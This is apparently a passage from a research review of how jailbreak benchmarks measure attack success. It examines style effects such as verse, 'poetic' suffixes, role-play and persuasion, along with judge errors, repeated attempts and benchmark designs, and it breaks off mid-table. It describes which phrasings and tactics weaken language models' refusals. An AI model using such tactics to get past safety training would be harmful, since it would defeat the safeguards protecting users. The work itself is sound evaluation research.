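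Style could therefore weaken refusal in two ways. It could keep the model from recognising the harm, as the metaphors in a poem might, or it could make refusal less likely even when the model recognises the harm. Zhao and colleagues found the second effect in some jailbreaks, which reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Those jailbreaks used added strings, persuasion and prompt templates, so the finding does not show that a phrase such as "create a list of" has the same effect.

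Fine-tuning also seems to work by the second route. *DataShield* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable inside models, but the models' tendency to comply grew. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that refusal signals survive.

When a model's internal states differ between malicious and harmless prompts, the difference may reflect phrasing as well as harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart by these states. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained with AdvBench and Alpaca was 99.5% accurate. The paper then replaced the harmful content of the AdvBench prompts with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. The probe labelled about four in five of these harmless prompts malicious, and its accuracy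 fell to 20.6%. When the paper also changed the phrasing, accuracy recovered to 96.0%.

The probe had largely learned to recognise how AdvBench prompts are worded. Researchers studying style therefore need to test the same content in several styles before they call an internal signal "harmfulness", though the finding doesn't show that the model itself uses the wording to decide whether to refuse. The direct intervention by Zhao and colleagues is less likely to have confused wording with harmfulness, because it changed the model's own judgement of a request.

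Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct internal evidence on style. They built a direction from the difference between alarming and neutral words, then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved Qwen3.5-4B along it when added to the end of a prompt. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime moved the model furthest towards refusal. Nearly all the words that moved it furthest in the opposite direction were about style, including "poetic", "whimsical" and "shakespearean".

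Adding each of ten such words to 96 harmful prompts lowered the refusal rate by 18.6 percentage points on average, compared with adding neutral words of the same length. "Poetic" lowered it by 36.1 points. The model usually treated the word as an instruction and answered in that style. Words the researchers had expected to make the prompts seem safe, such as "educational", "professional" and "fictional", had almost no effect.

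The appearance of style words at the bottom of the list is more convincing because the search was not designed to find them. It also fits the large effect of Shakespearean English on the untouched models. But Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, not harmful answers, and a whimsical answer may be of no use to an attacker. Their experiment also didn't test where the effect came from. They note that their results don't show that alignment created the direction, so superficial style alignment remains one possible explanation.

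### What an 8-billion-parameter model can show about commercial ones

The style-matching experiment shows that an imbalance of styles in fine-tuning data can make a model answer harmful requests in those styles more often. It can't show whether the effect exists in commercial models or how large it is there. Commercial developers generally don't publish their training data, and they may already include refusals in many styles. They also train with far more safety examples and several other methods, any of which could remove or hide the effect.

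The effect varies a lot even among models of the same size. Xiao and colleagues repeated the news and legal training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama. Without protection, ASR on matching requests rose by 6.3 points for news and 1.3 for legal documents, compared with 34.2 and 56.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reasoning model's ASR may have started higher and so had less room to rise. Even so, nobody could have predicted its results from those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and predicting a commercial model's results from either would be harder because it differs from both by much more.

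Guo and colleagues likewise tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and call the behaviour of frontier models an open question. The largest model Zhang and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters.

The findings apply most directly to organisations that fine-tune an open model for work in one style, such as legal drafting or news writing. They would in effect be repeating the experiment on similar models, often with more data, so a rise like the 56.7 points measured after legal training is a realistic risk. Including 50 refusals in the same style in the training data is an easy precaution.

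## How judge errors and extra attempts distort the comparison

Most of the experiments described so far compare measured ASRs, which can differ even for the same model if the judge makes different mistakes or each request gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Unequal numbers of attempts violate it, just as a drug trial would if it compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to be an accurate estimate of its quantity, and judge errors violate it.

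### Equal behaviour, unequal ASR

Let *a* be the true success rate, meaning the share of requests that really get a harmful answer by the standard the judge is supposed to apply. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these real successes that it catches. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly passes as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of all answers and failures make up 1 − *a*, so the share that the judge passes is

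$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is equally accurate on both:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ASR | 46% | 60% |

Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, the same number of which are harmful, and the judge gets 20 wrong for each system. For system A, it misses 12 harmful answers and marks 8 harmless ones as harmful. For system B, it misses 5 and wrongly marks 15 as harmful. System B therefore looks 14 percentage points less safe than system A, although they are equally safe. A fair comparison needs the judge to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate on both systems, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee either.

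Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. One attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

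### When the judge's errors depend on style

If the judge makes errors at the same rates on answers to styled and plain requests, it makes the effect of style look smaller. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a true effect of 10 points shows up as 8. If the error rates differ, the measured difference between styled requests (*s*) and plain ones (*p*) is

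$$\mathrm{ASR}_s-\mathrm{ASR}_p = (\mathrm{TPR}_p-\mathrm{FPR}_p)(a_s-a_p) + a_s(\mathrm{TPR}_s-\mathrm{TPR}_p) + (1-a_s)(\mathrm{FPR}_s-\mathrm{FPR}_p)$$

Only the term containing *a*ₛ − *a*ₚ reflects a change in how often the model gives harmful answers. The rest comes from the judge.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both prose and verse, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of harmless prose answers and 12% of harmless poems as harmful, ASR is 10.8% in prose and 19.8% in verse, a 9-point difference caused entirely by judge error. If the judge instead catches only 50% of harmful poems and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, ASR in verse falls to 6.8%. The same arithmetic applies to a judge that mistakes neatly numbered lists for useful instructions. When true success is rare, errors on harmless answers matter most, because most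 answers are harmless.

The FPR can also rise with a change of style even when the judge treats every style alike, because a vague or evasive answer is easier to mistake for a success than a plain refusal. Suppose 10 of 100 requests get a harmful answer in either style. In prose, the model refuses 80 and answers 10 harmlessly; in verse, it refuses 40 and answers 50 harmlessly. A judge that correctly labels every harmful answer and refusal but counts 20% of the harmless answers as successes will report an ASR of 12% in prose and 20% in verse. Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found rewordings that seemed to replace refusals with harmless answers, so this could easily happen in a real benchmark.

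In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) directly measured how style affects judges. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers and had a language model rewrite them as bullet lists, news reports and stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so any large change in a judge's verdicts must come from the change in style.

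The table shows the formula's results using the measured error rates and assuming a true success rate of 30%. A perfect judge would give 30% in every column.

| Judge | Original answers | Lists | News reports | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 42% | 37% | 37% | 29% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 22% | 23% | 20% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 37% | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 38% | 36% | 36% | 31% |

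Story form would lower the ASR by 13 points under HarmBench's classifier and raise it by 5 under Llama Guard. HarmBench's classifier comes closest to 30% on stories, even though it is least accurate there, because the harmful answers it misses roughly cancel out the harmless ones it counts as harmful. Each error rate is based on 50 answers, so one verdict moves it by 2 points, and many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

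Lists changed the verdicts very little. Llama Guard, which Xiao and colleagues used to check their main results, changed its verdict on the equivalent of one answer in 100. A bias towards lists therefore looks unlikely to explain much of the inflation measured with Llama Guard, although Eiras and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, Xiao and colleagues' main judge.

They did not test verse either, but the formula can be used to calculate how often judges would have to err to produce the ASRs that Bisconti and colleagues found, 8.1% in prose and 43.1% in verse. If the true rate was 8.1% in both, their judges must have wrongly flagged at least 38% of the harmless answers to verse prompts. Some judges do err about that often. The ensemble chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. Its developers had tuned it to miss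 as little harm as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. They add that both trained people and automated judges find narrative and other unusual formats harder to assess. But Bisconti and colleagues used different judges and had people decide the uncertain cases. Judge error probably accounts for some of their 35-point rise, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

### Testing judges against people

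The crudest judges make the largest errors. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results using keyword matching for refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's grading instructions. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had an ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. It ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3.

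The researchers then read the 50 answers from the Vicuna model that the classifier had graded for this attack. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. At most 19 could be real successes, yet the classifier had counted 40, so at least 21 of its verdicts were wrong. The true rate isn't necessarily 2.7%, because nobody had validated Qwen3's verdicts in this setting. For an attack that nests the request inside a fictional scene, the classifier was the stricter judge, reporting no successes while Qwen3 reported 37.3%.

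*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judges on two sets of answers that people had labelled. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models under five attacks, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini under eight attacks and leaves out refusals, so it concentrates on the doubtful cases. The most accurate judge on both sets was JADES, which splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's grading instructions came next, at 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% on JailbreakQR.

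The judge from JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, did noticeably worse. On JailMeter-Eva, its accuracy was 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were real ones. Mu's figures imply that it missed 18 of the 73 real successes and marked 30 of the 257 failures as successes. Its ASR would be 25.8%, fairly close to the true 22.1%, because the misses offset many of the false alarms. If the false alarms mostly came from one style or attack, a comparison between styles or attacks would be much less accurate than the overall ASR.

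Five of the six judges use a general-purpose language model, and Mu ran all five on the same one, an uncensored version of Qwen. The results therefore compare grading methods, and a released judge that runs on a different model may do better or worse. Both datasets are in English, and each comes from the developers of one of the judges, who may have built the same idea of success into both. JADES's developers made JailbreakQR, but JADES also scored higher than JailMeter on JailMeter's own dataset, so this overlap can't fully explain JADES's results. Neither dataset includes the same answer written in different styles, so high accuracy on these datasets doesn't show that a judge can fairly compare a poem with a paragraph.

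### Correcting the rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the ASR formula for the true success rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. In the example of the two systems, the estimator gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B, so the false difference disappears.

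The formula fails if TPR equals FPR, because the denominator is zero. Such a judge is as likely to flag a harmless answer as a harmful one, so its verdicts carry no information about *a*. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula can also give impossible values. With the error rates of the MLCommons ensemble, an ASR of 30% would give a true rate of −17%. A negative result usually means that the error rates were measured on answers unlike those in the benchmark. A judge might wrongly flag 38% of safe answers in a set full of disguised attacks but hardly any in a set of plain refusals.

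Correction also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that the benchmark has *n* requests and that people have labelled *m* harmful and *r* harmless answers to measure the judge's errors. The variance that Edwards and colleagues give for the corrected rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a)=\frac{1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{ASR}(1-\mathrm{ASR})}{n}+\frac{\hat a^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m}+\frac{(1-\hat a)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{r}\right]$$

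On stories, HarmBench's classifier had a true positive rate of 0.64 and a false positive rate of 0.14, each measured on 50 answers. If it gave an attack success rate of 29% on 200 story-style requests, correcting for these errors would change the rate only to 30%, but would raise the standard error from 3.2 percentage points to about 10, which is too large to detect a style effect of a few points.

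Measuring a judge's errors once and using them for every model saves labelling work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can make the comparison worse. Correcting systems A and B with their average error rates, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23, would give 38.3% and 61.7%, increasing the false difference from 14 points to 23.3. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, a correction with shared error rates made the more accurate of two models look clearly less accurate. That test concerned right and wrong answers, not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same.

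A study of style therefore needs separate error rates for each style as well as each model, and it needs labels for some of the answers that the judge rejected. Some evaluators already publish part of this. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives preliminary error rates for each model and each area of harm, with confidence intervals.

### Judges that agree and are all wrong

The close agreement between GPT-4o, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard in the 36-model study doesn't rule out a bias that all three share. If all three wrongly passed every vague poem, for example, they would still agree perfectly on those poems.

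*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors of this kind when it compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models under several attacks. For some of the harmful behaviours, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When three judges misjudged an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, even though each judge was right slightly more than half the time overall. The average of the judges' scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

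The paper concludes that judges are barely better than chance at assessing attacks, but this probably overstates how unreliable they are on an ordinary benchmark. To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only answers that a version of StrongREJECT's judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most obvious refusals, which any decent judge gets right. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, about 22%, so the first judge had been wrong about most of the sample. The result is good evidence that different judges tend to wrongly mark the same answers as harmful, but it can't give a TPR or an FPR for a whole benchmark.

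Superficial features of a text can bias many judges in the same way. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. Neither answer was safer, but nine judges favoured the apologetic one. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it almost every time, and GPT-4o nearly as consistently. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers had a much smaller effect, shifting that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Making answers longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points.

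Judges that agreed more with people weren't reliably more resistant to such features. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that an ordinary set of labelled answers can hide the problem, because a judge can score well by looking for apologies if most of the safe answers contain one. They also tried panels of judges that decided by majority vote. The best panel combined judges with opposite biases and was much steadier than most single judges, but apologies still swayed it. A majority vote cancels opposite biases but not a bias that most of the panel shares.

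Better instructions may not remove a shared bias. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their prior idea of it. To check the 36-model study for a shared bias, people would have to label a sample of answers to the original and stripped prompts without knowing which version of the prompt each answer came from.

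### More tries at the same request

Even with a perfect judge, two ASRs aren't comparable if they count different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an ASR of 89% for a method that varies a model's generation settings and 31% for the attack string of Zou and colleagues. The first method could use 392 answers per request, while the attack string got one. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 13B, the chance of success with a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random.

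A higher temperature gave more requests a small chance of success but made others less likely to succeed, so the average hardly moved. Best-of-*K* scoring, however, turns a small chance on each try into a large one over many tries.

One simple control for an attack that gets several attempts is to send the unchanged request the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0 and without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Another study had reported a success rate of 88% (±4 points) for the best of 17 attacks on the same model with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different judges, though they expect those judges to mostly agree.

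Nguyen and colleagues' results support that caution. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, and used the same published classifier that had produced the 83%. The classifier found at least one success for 80% of the requests, compared with 50% for Qwen3 and about 42% when the researchers read the answers informally. Some of the answers that the weaker judges wrongly counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. The 83% may be too high for the same reason, especially since a temperature of 2.0 produces more erratic text. Still, a single try at each request produced no successes under any of the three judges, so if the informal figure is roughly right, repetition alone got a harmful answer to about two requests in five.

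The number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, and the fictional-scene attack had 32%. But the rewriting attack could make up to 25 attempts, and the fictional-scene attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers per request, the rewriting attack's ASR fell to 16% and the fictional-scene attack's rose to 66%. They don't attribute the whole reversal to the number of answers, because they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which changed the prompts it could find.

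Extra attempts also make judge errors worse, because each try gives the judge another chance to count a harmless answer as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would produce an ASR of 39.5% after 50 independent tries per request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a real example in an attack that can make up to 10,000 randomly altered tries. The attack had the highest reported ASR on one model, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of judged successes that people confirmed. They recommend collecting several judged successes for each request instead of stopping at the first.

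Repeated tries can therefore turn a small difference in how a judge treats two styles into a large difference in ASR. If a judge marks 1% of harmless prose answers and 2% of harmless poems as harmful, 50 tries at each request would give an ASR of 39.5% in prose and 63.6% in verse, even if none of the answers were harmful. The effect is smaller with fewer tries but still matters. Panda and Rai's headline figures for emotional tone probably count a success under any of eleven tones. If so, an FPR of 1% alone would produce an ASR of about 10%, compared with 1% for the single try at each original prompt.

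## How current benchmarks and developers handle style

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* comes close to measuring attack strength because each model receives the same base prompts with and without an attack, but it doesn't report results by the style of those prompts. SORRY-Bench varies phrasing systematically, but it was designed to measure refusal in general, not to compare attacks.

### How MLCommons chooses its prompts

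To choose 264 prompts, MLCommons started with about 12,000 from the public practice set of AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. It sent these to 12 models and kept those with at least two answers that its judge labelled unsafe. Within each of 11 harm categories, it ranked the remaining prompts by number of safe answers and passed the top 75 to two reviewers, who chose 24. The reviewers favoured short, direct prompts that were easy to transform. This probably removed some elaborate styles, but MLCommons doesn't report how many of the 264 prompts ask for a list, an article or a script.

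If the judge makes mistakes, passing the two-answer rule is weak evidence that a prompt can draw out harmful content. With a false positive rate of 5%, a prompt that all 12 models refused would still get two or more unsafe verdicts about 12% of the time. In a category of 1,000 such prompts, about 120 would pass, more than the 75 that go forward. The ranking also puts prompts with only two unsafe verdicts at the top.

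The results give some reason to suspect that many prompts passed the screening by accident. Every selected prompt had an unsafe rate of at least 16.7% in the screening, yet the benchmark's eight models averaged 11.08% on the same prompts without an attack, and only 1.56% on those about violent crime. Another possible explanation is that the screening models were less safe. But if many prompts did pass by accident, the screening can't have selected strongly for styles that raise compliance.

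### Whether using the same prompts cancels their style

MLCommons's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the ASR with an attack minus the ASR without one, the same subtraction that defines attack strength. Across the eight models and 11 attacks, ASR rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of a base prompt's style only if style adds the same number of points to both rates. It doesn't if style and attack reinforce each other, as in the earlier example where one attack added 27 points to the intents alone and 40 to the styled prompts.

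Comparing attacked and unattacked prompts also doesn't cancel out the effect of style when the attack replaces the prompt's original style. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacks based on role-play and templates had a mean ASR of 35.7%, and those using a wrapper or structured format had 32.8%. Four other categories, including encodings and small perturbations of the text, ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, barely above the unattacked rate. The two most successful categories are also the most likely to change the form of the answer. The benchmark has no control that keeps the new format but drops the rest of the attack, so these results don't separate the effect of style from attack strength.

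The scoring rules may also make role-play attacks look more successful. An answer counts as unsafe if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable. A character in a story could endorse something harmful without giving useful instructions, and the judge might count the story as a success. On a sample of 40 answers, nine reviewers mostly agreed about which were unsafe (reliability 0.88) but agreed less about whether an answer treated the harm as acceptable (0.54).

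Judge errors could also account for part of the overall gap. The judge's false positive rate on the benchmark must be lower than the measured 37.9%, because the overall ASR under attack was only 18.65%, but it may still differ between attacked and unattacked prompts. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe answers to unattacked prompts and 10% of safe answers to attacked ones, and caught 84% of unsafe answers in both cases, the gap would be about 6 points even if the attacks had no effect.

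For three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, the gap was negative. The models may have failed to understand some of the transformed prompts, or the judge may have failed to decode their answers. They may also have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak, in which case the attack's style lowered ASR. MLCommons says it may test separately for refusals triggered by the form of an attack and those triggered by the harm requested, which would help control for style.

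### Keeping the most successful version of each attack

Most attacks can be configured in several ways. MLCommons tried different configurations of each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those with the highest ASR. With around 45 answers per configuration, luck strongly affects which one scores highest. If ten configurations of an attack all had a true ASR of 30%, the best of them would typically score about 40%.

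MLCommons used different prompts for the final test, so the published rates don't include this lucky excess. They do still reflect the choice of configuration, which gives an attack with many options an advantage over one with only one or two, because it has more chances to include a style that models tend to answer. The published rates are therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could achieve with each method, but they poorly reflect how the method performs in a typical configuration.

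The choice can also disadvantage particular models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo was one of the three development models and also one of the eight models in the benchmark. MLCommons acknowledges that the model's gap may be too high as a result.

### Grades relative to a reference model

MLCommons gives each model one grade for unattacked prompts and another for attacked ones. A model with an ASR of at most 0.1% is "Excellent". Otherwise, MLCommons divides the model's ASR by that of a reference model, which is the second safest of the three small models on unattacked prompts. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", below 1.5 is "Good", below 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor".

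The grade under attack depends on the full ASR, without subtracting the unattacked rate, so style can change a grade even when it cancels in the Resilience Gap. Suppose a model has an ASR of 12% on plain requests and the reference model has 6%. The ratio is 2, which earns a grade of "Fair". If a style pattern adds 8 percentage points to both rates, they become 20% and 14%, the ratio falls to 1.43, and the grade rises to "Good". Dividing by a reference removes the effect of style only if style multiplies both rates by the same factor.

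### SORRY-Bench's 20 variants

Xie and colleagues rewrote each of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts in 20 ways: six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four codes or ciphers and five translations. GPT-4 wrote the versions in different styles and those using persuasion. They tested eight models, the newest from 2024, and reported how each variant changed ASR. For the writing styles, the changes in percentage points were:

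| Writing style | Average change | Range across models | Models with a higher ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | −3.9 | −13 to +2 | 2 of 8 |
| Slang | +1.3 | −11 to +12 | 4 of 8 |
| Misspellings | +3.4 | −2 to +12 | 6 of 8 |
| Uncommon dialects | +5.0 | −4 to +14 | 5 of 8 |
| Role play | +11.3 | −4 to +30 | 6 of 8 |
| Technical terms | +13.5 | +8 to +19 | 8 of 8 |

The base prompts are imperatives, so the first row shows the effect of rephrasing them as questions. Almost all of the drop comes from Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat, whose ASR fell by 8 to 13 points. The other five models changed by at most 2 points, which could easily be chance. A benchmark written in imperatives would therefore show a larger difference between these two groups than one written in questions.

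Technical terms raised ASR in every model. Style may not be the only cause, because a technical term can replace an everyday word that would have made the model more likely to refuse. Persuasion had much larger effects, raising ASR by an average of roughly 27 to 45 points depending on the technique. Codes and ciphers mostly lowered ASR because the models couldn't interpret them, although two of the four raised it for GPT-4o.

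Formatting that users never see can affect ASR as much as writing style does. When Xie and colleagues left out the markers that normally set off the user's message, ASR rose by 7 to 30 points for Llama 2 and Gemma models but barely changed for Llama 3 models.

SORRY-Bench's headline score uses only the base prompts, and the variants are reported separately as differences from it, which keeps the effects of phrasing visible. But no variant removes the original style pattern, so the variants can't replace the style-removal test in the 36-model study. Some base prompts are requests for an article or a step-by-step guide, for example, and a slang or misspelled version may well keep that request.

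The judge always compared the answer with the base prompt, so rewording the request didn't change what counted as success. People also labelled 3,520 answers to the variants, which would be enough for a rough check of the judge on each variant, but Xie and colleagues report only its agreement with people across base prompts and variants together (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). They warn that a bulleted answer can look like compliance when it isn't, particularly after a persuasive request. Such errors could explain part of the rise from persuasion but are unlikely to explain most of it, because the judge correctly recognised 91% of refusals overall.

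*PsychoSafe* (2026) tests refusals on 19 of the 20 variants, leaving out the question variant. *MAGIC* (2026) lists the variants among its fine-tuning datasets. A model trained on them could learn to refuse these rewordings specifically, so its scores on them would be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar styles.

### Other benchmarks

The MLCommons researchers also reviewed earlier jailbreak benchmarks, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, a fixed set of harmful behaviours with shared settings and published attack prompts. They mention no requirement in any of the three to report an unattacked score or label prompts by style. They note that some benchmarks test unattacked prompts, but that each defines harm differently, so their baselines aren't comparable. Another benchmark, SG-Bench, tests whether safe behaviour holds across different forms of prompt.

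*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. This measure handles repeated attempts well, because each one adds to the cost. It doesn't separate style from attack strength, since an attacker who finds a cheap and effective style will use it.

### What developers publish

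OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, which attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as safe only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget. OpenAI reports the fixed test by area of risk and the adaptive test by number of attempts. It does not break down either test's results by phrasing or format, and it gives no score for the same requests without an attack.

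The fixed prompts also give newer models an advantage, because attackers designed them to beat older ones. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of all possible attacks, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of attacks that beat the first model, the first would fail nearly every time and the second about 20% of the time, even though they are equally robust. OpenAI acknowledges that this design explains its older models' lower scores. To test whether the improvement is more general, it took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

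OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without refusal rates for the same requests with no jailbreak applied, we can't tell how much of the 32.5-point difference comes from resistance to jailbreaks and how much from stricter refusal of the underlying requests.

OpenAI has previously chosen test prompts based on how its models responded to them. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI applied jailbreaks to StrongREJECT's base prompts and removed the examples that all its models had handled safely. Removing them makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate and may leave a higher proportion of prompts whose style helps them succeed. Some of the recorded failures were also grading errors.

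Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a separate test of harmful requests sent in a single message. The main figures combine requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, with 99.53% compared with 98.54%. The text around the same request can therefore change which of two models ranks higher.

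Anthropic tests resistance to cyber jailbreaks with an automated attacker that can call the model up to 400 times and, when blocked, return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal in a test environment. This largely prevents an answer's style from misleading the judge, because a well-formatted but useless answer won't achieve the goal. However, the method works only for harms that a program can verify, and the attacker can still change style and tactics together.

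The table compares these practices.

| Source | Unattacked baseline | Style varied separately | Number of attempts fixed | Judge checked by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Yes, same base prompts | No | Yes, one answer per prompt | No, overall error rates only |
| SORRY-Bench | Yes, base prompts | Yes, six writing styles and 14 other variants | Yes, one answer per prompt for most models | No, overall agreement only |
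| OpenAI, fixed jailbreak set | Not reported | Not reported | Fixed set of prompts | Not reported |
| OpenAI, adaptive attackers | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, results by budget | Not reported |
| Anthropic, single-message requests | Yes, but not paired with attacks | Seven languages, combined in the main figures | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, automated cyber attacker | Not reported | No | Yes, up to 400 calls | Automated check of the goal instead |
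| Google, 2026 system cards | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

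## A benchmark design that separates style from attack strength

Before deciding what to do about style, a benchmark's designers have to decide what they want to measure. Three common questions need three different numbers:

| Question | Number to report |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse this harmful request when someone asks plainly? | ASR on plain requests |
| How often do harmful requests succeed in the styles people really use? | ASR averaged over styles, weighted by how common each one is |
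| How much does an attack help? | Attack strength, measured separately in each style |

We can't answer any of these questions from an ASR measured on prompts in whatever styles their writers chose, unless the mix of styles happens to match real use.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend first writing down a threat model that defines exactly what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the benchmark represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries they get. If ordinary users ask for lists because they like them, style is a feature of the request population, and the benchmark should include requests for lists about as often as users make them. If an attacker picks a style because it works, style is one of the attacker's options. A style that comes only from the habits of the benchmark's writers is a bias that they should remove.

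Whether a prompt style is a bias or part of the risk therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A company that runs a legal drafting tool should test harmful requests in legal style, because most of its users will write that way. A developer that wants to know whether refusal training covers a new kind of harm should use plain requests, since a legal format could raise or lower ASR for reasons unrelated to that harm.

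Xiao and colleagues advise designers to organise malicious intents by domain and severity, find frequent styles in records of real conversations, and report models' scores both on the intents alone and on the intents combined with those styles. This would make it easier to compare models whose training data contained different styles. The advice is sound but incomplete, because it does not include a condition with an attack. The intents alone should also be written as plain requests, since cutting prompts to fragments in the 36-model study removed more than their style.

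### Four versions of each request

The smallest design that covers all three questions sends every request in four versions: plain, styled, plain with an attack, and styled with the same attack. A harmless plain request might be "Explain how to repair a bicycle tyre", and its styled version "Create a list that explains how to repair a bicycle tyre." The attack, perhaps an added string of characters, is then applied to both. Here are invented results for two models:

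| | Plain | Styled | Plain with attack | Styled with attack |
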